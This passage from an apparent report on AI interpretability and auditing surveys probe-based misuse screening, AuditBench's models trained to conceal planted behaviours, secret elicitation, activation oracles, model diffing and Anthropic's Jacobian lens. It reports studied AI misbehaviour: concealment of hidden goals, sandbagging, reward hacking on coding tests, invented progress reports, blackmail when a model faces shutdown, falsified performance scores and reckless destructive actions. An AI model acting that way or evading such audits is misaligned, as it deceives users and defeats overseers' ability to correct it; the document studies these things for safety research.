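As in the sycophancy example, a probe's success does not show that the model uses the property it detects. Suppose two entries of an activation are both 1 for medical messages and 0 for all others, but the later layers use only the first entry. A probe trained on the second entry would be perfectly accurate, yet changing that entry would not affect the output. In practice, AxBench found that the linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering.

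Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested both detection and use on an agent's decision to call a tool. They trained linear probes on the activations of two small reasoning models, recorded just before the first reasoning token, to predict whether the model would call a tool. The probes' AUROC was above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. They then computed a steering vector, the difference between the mean activations for the two decisions, and added or subtracted it while the models ran. The table shows how many decisions changed at the highest steering strength, with 100 test cases in each direction.

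| Model and benchmark | Stopped calling a tool | Started calling a tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A steering vector from an unrelated task changed no decisions, so the direction does affect tool use. But the size of the effect varied widely, even though the probes worked well in all four cases. On When2Call, subtracting the vector from GLM's activations prevented only about one tool call in ten, and a stronger edit barely helped. The model may rely mostly on other information, or a single vector may be too crude an edit. The prompt also lists the available tools, so the probe may partly be detecting whether any of them suits the request.

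A probe can be useful for some kinds of monitoring even if the model does not use the information the probe detects, as long as the correlation between the probe's output and the property holds on new tasks. Tatsat and Shater propose sending an agent's next step for review if their probe indicates that the agent needs a tool but the agent is about to continue without one. A second probe estimates the risk of the next action, from low for looking up information to high for logging in or sending a message to an outsider.

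### Screening with a probe and checking with a prompted model

Because probes are cheap and prompted models are usually more robust, several groups combine them. A probe scores every message, and a language model checks only the doubtful ones. If the probe refers 5% of the million messages, the model's check costs about $25 instead of $500. However, the screening limits what the system can catch. If the probe refers 95% of the real cases and the model recognises 80% of those, the system catches 76%.

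McKenzie and colleagues sent the messages whose probe scores were closest to the median to a language model, then averaged its scores with the probe's. This often performed as well as the language model alone while using a half to a third of the compute. Adding a language model helped even when that model was worse than the probe, which suggests that the two make different mistakes. The researchers advise against choosing messages near the median in a real product, because half the messages in their test sets are high-stakes, whereas the median message in ordinary traffic is almost certainly harmless.

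Google's version uses two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, for the probe's score s:

- if s ≤ τ₁, the system treats the prompt as harmless
- if τ₁ < s < τ₂, it asks the language model
- if s ≥ τ₂, it treats the prompt as an attack.

Referring 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Kramár and colleagues also report outperforming Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, which presumably means referring about 2% of prompts. Their findings informed the misuse probes Google now runs in public versions of Gemini.

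Anthropic developed its system to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier design with two language models. The smaller model used about a third as much compute as the larger one. It screened every conversation and referred about 10% of them to the larger model. If a check by the larger model takes 1 unit of compute, the average conversation takes 0.33 units for screening and 0.10 for the second check, so screening accounts for 77% of the total.

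The later design replaces the small model with a linear probe, which scores the reply while Claude is writing it. During training, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over several consecutive tokens so that one unusual token could not make a whole conversation look harmful. When the probe refers a conversation for a second check, the system combines a probe's score with that of a separate language model. This design uses an eighth as much computation as the earlier one and less than a fortieth as much as the single language model that Anthropic first used to check every conversation. Even if screening took no computation, the earlier design would still use about a quarter of its original total, so the second check must also have come to use less computation or run less often.

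In a trial on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of conversations, compared with 0.38% for the version Anthropic had published a year earlier. Even if every flag were a false alarm, the rate would be far below the 1% false-positive rate that most studies use, and few ordinary users would notice.

A customer of a closed model can't use a probe for screening but can still build the two-model version by prompting. Anthropic's two-model design used 5.4 times less compute than checking everything with its original classifier, although a factor of three in that reduction came from a newer, more efficient version of the larger model.

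## Searching for hidden behaviour with and without internals

A probe can only detect a property that its training examples illustrate. An auditor checking a new model for unwanted tendencies usually has no such examples and may not know what to look for. To compare tools for this open-ended search, researchers train *model organisms*, which are models with a secret tendency, and count how often auditors who haven't been told the tendency find it. In a comparison on 56 of these models, the best tools used only text, although current chat APIs rarely support them. Tools that read or edit activations helped mainly with the models that were easiest to audit.

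### The models and the investigator in AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play PRISM-4, a fictional model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery, appear in many ordinary replies. Others appear only in certain settings. For example, one version favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another invents citations when someone asks for sources on AI safety.

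The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways:

- With *demonstrations*, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that show the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones.
- With *documents*, they trained it on 40,000 invented texts about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

Many of the resulting models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them to conceal it. They used a language model to draw out confessions and rewrite them as harmless replies. The weaker form of training used only the rewritten replies. The stronger form, called KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two forms of concealment training gives 56 models.

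The investigator is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target model and set the target's system prompt, and in most tests it has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The run counts as a success if a classifier marks any of the ten as correct. This criterion is generous, because someone auditing a real model would still have to work out which guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 runs.

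Three of the prompting tools change how the target produces text. The agent can prefill the start of a reply, have the target continue raw text without a chat template, or have it write the user's next message. The last of these is included because the target may have learned to hide the behaviour only in the assistant's replies. Each tool also has a *scaffolded* version, in which another language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs the target on all of them and returns the results. Another tool gives the agent summaries of conversations that Petri, an automated auditing program, has already held with the target.

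The five white-box tools are a logit lens, a sparse autoencoder, two kinds of steering vector and an *activation oracle*, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. One kind of steering vector pushes the target model towards honesty, and the other pushes it towards the sort of reply it gives after a prefilled confession.

### Which tools found the behaviour

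The table gives success rates over all 56 models. Every row includes ordinary chat.

| Investigator's tools | Successful runs |
| --- | --- |
| Plain chat only | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user messages | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefill | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The effect of the white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target. The next table compares the average of all five with plain chat.

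| How the behaviour was planted | Concealment training | White-box average compared with plain chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | Weaker | 6.7 points higher (46.9% against 40.2%) |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points lower |
| Demonstrations | Weaker | 0.9 points higher (34.4% against 33.5%) |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | 3.8 points lower |

The models in the last row were hard to audit with any tool. Nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than plain chat on these models, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

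How the models were trained also explains much of the success of scaffolded text completion. The tool reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups of document-trained models, but its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the demonstration-trained models. A model trained on documents about PRISM-4 will tend to write more of them when it continues raw text, so the tool is unusually well suited to half of the test set.

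The most successful tools are black-box, but they require control over the chat template, which a chat API normally applies. The latest Claude and GPT models have no documented prefill feature, so their customers are closest to the plain-chat condition, which had a success rate of 35.5%. Someone who runs an open-weight model can use all three scaffolded tools without recording activations.

### One case for internals and one for prompts

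One hidden behaviour is a bias against regulating AI, which appears when a user discusses specific legislation. On the document-trained model with weaker concealment training, the agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle. The autoencoder showed active features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias became visible.

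Internals helped here but were not necessary, because scaffolded prefill and scaffolded text completion each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs. The case also makes the autoencoder look more useful than it generally was. Sheshadri and colleagues chose this case as an illustration from 672 combinations of model and extra tool, and they report that autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of model.

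In the other case, the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. This is like the earlier question of whether a model answers conservatives and liberals differently, except that nobody had told the agent which groups to compare. Plain chat rarely revealed the behaviour, and none of the white-box tools helped. With scaffolded user messages, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs on a document-trained model and 14 of 16 on a demonstration-trained one. When the model wrote messages as the user, it invented people who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tried claiming to work at various AI companies and saw that the feedback differed.

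The white-box tools probably failed because of the prompts they used. The autoencoder, logit lens and oracle all worked on activations from 50 fixed, general prompts. If no Anthropic researcher appears in a prompt, the model may not represent its special treatment of them at all, in which case no tool could find it in the activations. Researchers with access to activations still need to find an input that triggers the behaviour.

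### Why useful evidence did not always help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained good evidence of the behaviour, without involving the agent. Tools that did well on this check often failed to raise the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and give three reasons for it.

Plain text completion was a good tool, but agents never called it in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When agents had prefill, they often started the target's response with words it would probably have used anyway. Scaffolding helped because it produced varied inputs without relying on the agent to think of them.

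Other tools drew the agent away from tests that would have worked. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with plain chat. They found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for plain chat, but a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60.

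Recognising evidence for a known behaviour is easier than guessing the behaviour from the evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returns the expected test results. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which is a strong hint to anyone who already knows about the cheating, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code.

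A more capable investigator might narrow this gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect scaffolding to matter less as agents improve. AuditBench therefore measures how useful each tool is to one particular agent, and a skilled person might get more out of the same tool.

People played the same game in a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, and three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting errors in its reward system, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. One model and four teams are too few to separate the effect of a team's access from the effect of its skill. Repeating the game with the same players wouldn't help, because they now know the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes another game, in which black-box access was not enough for human auditors to identify models that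 deliberately underperformed on tests.

### Getting a model to reveal a secret

An auditor's task is easier when the auditor knows what kind of secret to look for. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three types of model to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it:

- The Taboo model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it.
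- The Side Constraint model follows an instruction encoded in the prompt, such as to reply in three sentences, and doesn't reveal it.
- The User Gender model answers as if it knew the user was a woman (or, in another version, a man).

A small language model acted as the auditor. It was given the type of secret, one exchange, and the output of one tool. For the User Gender model, the auditor chose between two answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

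When the auditor's prompts asked for the secret directly, the best tool was prefill, which starts the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:". This method and a similar one, in which the model completed the user's message, succeeded more than 90% of the time on the Side Constraint and User Gender models. No tool worked well on the Taboo model, whose training had strongly suppressed the secret word. Asking for the word in another language improved the results.

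The logit lens and the sparse autoencoder also helped on the Side Constraint and User Gender models, but less than prefill did. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that this is because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the activations during the refusal may contain no trace of it. On ordinary prompts, where the model has to use what it knows, both tools raised the auditor's success rate in most settings. They gave almost no benefit on the original, untrained models, which shows that the useful signal came from the planted knowledge.

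### Activation oracles

A logit lens gives an auditor a list of words, and an autoencoder gives a list of features. An activation oracle answers questions in sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs from a copy of the target model. The user records activations from the target and writes a prompt for the oracle, such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" Each question mark before the question holds a place for one recorded vector. At each of these positions, after the oracle's second layer, the software makes the edit

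h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

where h is the oracle's own activation and v is the recorded one. If h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 20), then h has length 5, v points along (0, 1), and the result is (3, 9). The scaling gives every recorded vector the same strength relative to the oracle's activation, whichever layer it came from.

An untrained copy would not interpret these vectors reliably, so Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on about a million examples. Some examples were questions about the target's system prompt, others were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest required the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded ones. Training took 90 GPU-hours for Llama 3.3 70B. The training data included no activations from a model with a planted secret.

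The oracle could still report some of the secrets in the models of Cywiński and colleagues, and it did better than the best earlier white-box method on two types of model. It named the secret word in 21% of cases on the Taboo models, up from 4%, and scored 59% on the Side Constraint model, up from 52%. Prefill, a black-box method, had scored over 90% on the Side Constraint model, but the oracle matched or beat the best black-box method on the other two types.

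An oracle's answers are hard to trust because it may invent details. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) also describes a problem called *text inversion*. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues implies that activations identify the prompt that produced them. An oracle can therefore reconstruct the text and answer from that, as any reader of the text could, in which case a correct answer reveals nothing about the model's hidden state.

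Bauer and colleagues wrote new training questions that are hard to answer from the text alone, supplied activations from five layers instead of one, and made the injected vectors stronger. On their own benchmark, where 0 is chance, these and other changes raised the score from 0.244 to 0.435. The improved oracles still hallucinate often. The researchers also found that reading the target's chain of thought gives the same insight in many settings.

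Two precautions make an oracle's answers more useful. Some oracles answer "No" to almost every yes-or-no question, so comparing the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No" works better than reading the written answer. On one sycophancy test, the written answers were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, while the log-probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.83. For open questions, the user can ask ten times and keep an answer only if it comes up at least eight times. On the Taboo task, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but left only 19.4% of cases with an answer.

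### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

If an auditor has both the original model and its fine-tuned version, any difference between them is a clue. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on 10,000 random web texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference at a middle layer:

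δ = mean(h_fine-tuned − h_original)

They then turned δ into words in two ways. They inserted it into a prompt in which the model repeats whatever word it sees, and looked at which words the model predicted. They also used δ as a steering vector and read what the fine-tuned model wrote. One model had learned to love cats after training only on sequences of numbers. With the first method, its most probable words included "cat" and "kitty". With steering, it wrote about a cat café when asked for a joke about a barista.

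An agent built on GPT-5 used these results to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning for 33 models. It could also send prompts to both versions of each model. A grader scored the agent's descriptions from 1 to 5. A score of 2 generally meant the agent had identified the broad subject, and higher scores required details.

| Agent's access | Prompts allowed | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
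| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation differences and chat | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

This is the strongest result for internals among these studies, but it depends on how narrow the fine-tuning was. When every training example concerns the same subject, the model can reduce its training error by always representing that subject, even on unrelated text. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the original model's values. This made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting their training data, and made two of the three better at predicting ordinary text.

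Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of unrelated text and training examples, the agents' average score never exceeded 2 in any setting. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. The document-trained models in AuditBench may carry the same kind of trace, which would help explain why white-box tools did best on them.

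Customers of closed models can compare two versions only by their replies. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested two automatic ways of comparing replies, using 1,000 prompts from real users. In one, a language model describes how each pair of replies differs, and software groups the descriptions into general claims. In the other, a separate model with a sparse autoencoder reads the replies, and software looks for features that are more active for one version. These activations come from the reading model, not from the models being compared.

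The two methods produced similarly accurate claims. Both detected that a model trained on risky financial advice now gave harmful advice. Only the language-model method detected that the model's replies had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68. The autoencoder method tended to describe small details of the text, such as more frequent use of table-drawing characters.

Neither method discovered that a version of the User Gender model assumed its user was a woman. No reply stated the assumption, and few of the 1,000 prompts called for a reply that would reveal it. Kempf and colleagues think that access to internals might have revealed it. But an auditor using prefill had uncovered the same kind of secret in more than 90% of cases, also without internals. That auditor knew the secret was the user's gender, whereas the comparison methods had to discover the subject. For this secret, knowing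 what to ask probably helped more than access to activations would have.

### What planted behaviours can show about natural ones

When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, they know what an auditor should find, so they can count the auditor's misses as well as its successes. If an audit for natural behaviours finds nothing, there may have been nothing to find. But planting a behaviour can also change the model in ways that make a tool look better or worse than it would on a natural behaviour.

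Narrow training can make white-box tools look more effective than they are. In an early draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo and User Gender models without ordinary conversations. This left patterns in the activations that made white-box methods unrealistically effective on the Taboo model. They then retrained the models with ten times as many unrelated examples as secret-related ones, and the final results come from the retrained models.

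Damage from training can have the opposite effect. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as when to recommend buying a car. On average, these models kept only 86% of the original model's score for chat quality. Retraining them with DPO, a method that uses pairs of better and worse replies, restored most of the lost ability. Where general knowledge and chat quality recovered most, the logit lens also became better at revealing the rule. A poor result from the lens before retraining could therefore have reflected damage to the models rather than a weakness of the lens.

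Wang and colleagues then planted three biases in Llama 3.1 8B, including a tendency to choose low doses for Asian patients, and had an agent audit 163 versions of the model. All three white-box tools helped the agent find the race bias, but honesty steering made it worse at finding one about age. Audits by prompting worked best on models that mentioned the bias in their chain of thought (a correlation of 0.79). White-box tools revealed more about models with the race bias if those models had kept more of their medical knowledge, but less about models with a gender bias if they had kept more of their chat quality. No simple correction would therefore turn a result on damaged models into one for healthy models. Wang and colleagues describe all these links as correlations, not proven causes.

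The advice on how to build better test models also conflicts. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. Wang and colleagues found that mixing in chat data made the models' reasoning easier to tell apart from the original's in all six comparisons. Their own models had almost no readable trace in their activations to begin with, so the mixing had nothing to fix. They instead suggest moving the weights part of the way back to the original:

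W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_trained

In one model with the age bias, setting q to 0.8 left the bias about as strong as before and brought the model's medical accuracy and reasoning closer to the original model's. When q was below about 0.6, the bias became too weak for a useful test.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that about 11% of the training pairs for their stronger concealment training mistakenly contained a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been. The affected models had learned to finish a reply and then invent the user's answer. The worst model did so in 66.3% of test replies. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. The rate for that model fell to 0.6%.

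AuditBench's success rates are poor estimates of the chance that an auditor would find a natural flaw. Natural tendencies come from several stages of training on varied data, and the model may represent them more diffusely than a behaviour planted in one short run. The auditor may also have no clean earlier version of the model to compare with. AuditBench's comparisons between tools are more useful, if they hold across different ways of training the targets. Varied, automatically generated prompts help a lot on document-trained models, but most of this benefit disappears on the hardest models. White-box tools help on average with some training methods and hurt with others. Neither result supports a general ranking of prompting and internals for finding natural behaviours.

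Natural differences between models can also serve as a test if they can be verified independently. Kempf and colleagues applied their methods to a stable and a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Using both methods, they found that the preview used more tables, a difference Google had not documented. A direct count confirmed this, with tables in 13.9% of the preview's replies and 0.7% of the stable version's. Counting works for formatting, but nobody has an equivalent way to confirm a concealed tendency.

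## What developers' own researchers do with internals

Kempf and colleagues had to compare two versions of Gemini by their replies. Researchers at the company that trains a model can also compare the internals of its versions, sometimes before either is released. They use this access for basic research and for the safety assessments that companies publish with new models. In those assessments, they mostly use internals to check or explain the results of prompted tests, and outsiders can't repeat this work.

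### What staff can reach, and what limits them

A single Anthropic study shows how much access the company's researchers have to its models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) read and edited activations in four closed models, from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, and computed gradients through the models. They compared a finished model with its *base model*, the version before it is trained to act as an assistant. They also retrained Haiku 4.5 to test one of their predictions.

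A developer's staff can use intermediate versions of a model and its training data too. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, the company trained a sparse autoencoder on a snapshot of the model from later in training, at a layer about two-thirds of the way up. The autoencoder's features have labels such as "avoiding suspicion" and "security bypass". Researchers used gradients to estimate which features had affected the model's output.

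Very large models are hard to work with even for people who hold the weights. Neel Nanda, who created TransformerLens, leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In his part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), he expects that for models too large for a backward pass on one machine, getting that pass to run at all would be most of the work of applying Anthropic's method. When he wrote, his group had tried the method on open-weight Qwen models, and he still hoped to use it in audits of Gemini.

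Researchers are also short of time. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview review its alignment report on Claude Opus 4.7, and the model wrote that the team had produced the evaluation under real time pressure. A model's comment is weak evidence about working conditions, but Anthropic chose to publish it.

### Internals in system cards

A *system card* is the report on capabilities and safety that a developer publishes with a model. Anthropic's researchers wanted to know whether Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, behaved well only because it recognised the tests as tests. According to the contents list of the model's system card, they inhibited its internal representations of evaluation awareness and tested it for misaligned actions, deception and sycophancy. They also ran a biology test, presumably to see whether the edit damaged the model's knowledge.

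In April, Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.7's internal representation of being tested, and the model's deceptive behaviour rose more sharply than in earlier generations. Anthropic called this moderately concerning and released the model.

In the card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic uses internals to interpret bad behaviour that tests using prompts had already found. The model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic writes that its interpretability analyses indicate the model is "aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them", which makes an innocent misunderstanding less likely. Anthropic judged the model's overall alignment to be better than that of every earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, the latter of which it roughly matched.

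OpenAI's main concern with GPT-6 Astra was its ability to carry out cyberattacks, which can be tested through its behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) places the model at the company's Critical level for cybersecurity because it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A successful attack in a test proves that a model has this ability, regardless of its activations.

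Google has published less. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of system cards, complains in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro named many tests without giving their results. Google does use internals in its products, for example in its misuse probes for Gemini.

### Counting the evidence in one card

The contents list of the Opus 4.6 card allows a rough count for sections 6.4 to 7.5, which cover parts of the alignment and model welfare assessments. The count includes each lowest-level heading once, except overviews and methodology, with headings classified by their titles and the section they belong to.

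| Evidence | Headings | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text alone | Sabotage ability, encoded content in the reasoning, deliberate underperformance, behavioural welfare tests, training data review, "answer thrashing" | 6 |
| Tests in the section on inhibiting evaluation awareness | Behavioural audits, agentic misalignment, deception and sycophancy, biology knowledge, unspoken evaluation awareness | 5 |
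| Other work on internals | Comparison of models' internals, emotion-related features | 2 |

Seven of the thirteen headings involve internals, but five of those seven belong to one experiment that adds an internal edit to prompted tests. The share of headings that involve internals is very probably much lower across the whole card. Section 6.4 starts on page 143, and this part of the card includes two sections devoted to internals.

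### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues wanted to find the words a model is in a position to say, even if it doesn't say them. Their tool, the *Jacobian lens* (J-lens), is a logit lens that first corrects for how later layers change the way the model represents information.

A *Jacobian* is a table of gradients. Here it lists how fast each entry of the last layer's vector changes with each entry of an earlier layer's vector. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over 1,000 prompts, over token positions t, and over the same and all later positions t′:

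J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

J-lens(h) = softmax(W Norm(J h))

W and Norm are the same as in the logit lens, which is the special case where J is the identity matrix. A trained lens can output the model's final answer before the model has computed it, whereas the Jacobian measures how a tiny change to the activation would affect what the model is likely to say, now or later.

Suppose a toy model of width 3 has an output matrix with the row (1, 0, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1, 0) for "ant". The later layers and J both swap the first two entries of an activation. For the activation (0, 3, 5), the logit lens gives "ant" a score of 3 and "spider" a score of 0. The J-lens multiplies the activation by J first, which gives (3, 0, 5), so it correctly scores "spider" higher.

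Each row of W J gives the direction for one word at the chosen layer. In this example, the direction is (0, 1, 0) for "spider" and (1, 0, 0) for "ant". To swap the two words, the researchers exchange the activation's coordinates along these directions and leave everything else unchanged, so (0, 3, 5) becomes (3, 0, 5).

The lens gave mostly noise in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers and showed the next token in the last few. In the layers between, it often showed words that were in neither the prompt nor the reply. Typically about 25 word directions were active at once, and together they never explained more than 10% of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues call this small part of the activations the *J-space*.

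### Testing whether the model uses these words

To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out the unnamed animal. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the answer that matched the new word in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

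Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, as one would expect if the model first finds the animal and then its number of legs. This is evidence against the possibility that the direction for "spider" already contains a little of the answer "8", since both swaps should then work at the same depth.

The researchers also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. They built a vector for each concept by averaging activations, without using the lens, and split it into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. They then swapped each part separately. The first column of results in the table covers prompts that ask the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. A swap counts as a success there if it puts the new item among the model's five most probable outputs. For two-step questions, the new answer has to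 be the most probable output.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |

The part of the vector inside the J-space made up only about 6% to 15% of its variance but produced most of its effect. Much of the remainder's effect also went through the J-space. When the researchers held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values, the remainder's effect fell from 28% to 6%.

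The swap did not affect every task. After a Spanish passage, changing "Spanish" to "French" in Sonnet 4.5's internals made the model name the language as French and give Victor Hugo as a famous author in it, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the ten most active word directions at every position also affected some tasks much more than others. When they were removed across most of the middle layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, while scores for multiple-choice questions and judging sentiment hardly changed.

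Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the *global workspace* in a neuroscience theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences. The J-space's selectivity matters more to an auditor than the analogy, because a well-practised bad habit could bypass the J-space and never appear in the lens.

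### What the lens adds to an audit

In one audit, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for recent interpretability research and received fabricated results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model didn't mention this and reported invented progress instead. The J-lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" in the model's internals when it read the false results, so it had probably taken them for an attack. From the text alone, the model seems to be hiding bad news about its developer. The J-lens readings suggest that it had a different reason, although the invented progress was still dishonest.

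The researchers tested Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where an AI email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. The researchers then removed the model's internal directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The model then wrote such statements in only 3% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%).

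Nanda points out a weakness in this experiment. Removing these directions may just stop the model from writing "this is fictional" in its reasoning, and the missing sentence could then change what it does next. He still expects some real effect, because the unedited model never attempted blackmail in the roughly 52 runs where it left its suspicion unstated. If the true blackmail rate in those runs had been 7% and the runs were independent, the chance of seeing none would have been about 2%.

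He considers the lens more useful for suggesting explanations than for confirming them, and expects many false positives. The lens also has no direction for a concept that takes more than one token. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words that the reader has to put together.

In-house researchers can also act on what they find. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 only on what it should say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. On a test of whether it would admit to a fabricated software bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, even though nobody asked it to reflect during the test. When the researchers removed the model's internal directions for words such as "honest" and "ethical", the score rose to 0.22.

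### Checking claims about a closed model

On 22 September 2026, OpenAI (2026) corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a public test of health conversations, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. An outsider with API access could have caught this kind of error by running the test. They could also run the blackmail scenario and count the results, but could not check what happened after Anthropic removed the directions. Publishing Claude's lens wouldn't help, because customers don't have access to the activations it is applied to.

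Anthropic has partly addressed this by making the method available for other models. *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announces open-source code and an interactive demonstration on open-weight models, built with Neuronpedia. At least one outside author has reproduced a small example on an open model, in *J-Space*.

The lens is cheap enough for others to build. Building it takes one backward pass per prompt for each entry in the activation. For a model as wide as Llama 3.3 70B, 1,000 prompts would require 8.2 million passes, but ten prompts work almost as well and need only about 82,000. Nanda's group used four prompts to build a rough lens for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model in about an hour on eight H200 GPUs, which would cost about $24 at $3 per GPU-hour.

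Their main replication, which used Qwen 3.6 27B and 25 prompts of 128 tokens, had mixed results. They skipped the first four tokens of each prompt because those tokens have unusually large activations.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
| --- | --- |
| Swapping the item that the model names | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind during another task | Moderate success |
| Division of the layers into bands | Similar, but less clean |
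| Reading and swapping concepts across languages | Replicated |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step |
| Planned rhymes and multi-step arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda considers the core claims replicated and attributes the failures to possible mistakes by his group or to a weaker model. But two-step questions, rhymes and arithmetic test silent reasoning most directly, and he found those results on Claude the most convincing. The replication therefore supports the lens as a way of reading concepts much better than it supports the account of how Claude reasons.

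Anthropic also invited outside reviewers, including Nanda, who works for a competitor. Two others, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, exchanged several rounds of questions with the researchers while the paper was still changing. In their draft, Dehaene and Naccache asked whether concepts enter the J-space gradually or all at once. Anthropic's researchers then added an experiment that fed the model mixtures of two country names. Early layers reflected the mixture, while later ones represented one country or the other.

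Such a review can expose a missing control or an alternative explanation, but Anthropic chose the reviewers, and they commented on experiments its own staff had run. Gurnee and colleagues report that, in a pre-release audit, "manipulation" appeared in the lens while Opus 4.6 was falsifying a performance score. Neither the reviewers' comments nor a replication on Qwen can verify this. That would take someone independent with access to Claude's activations, such as an evaluator working inside the company.

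## How outside researchers obtain deeper access to closed models

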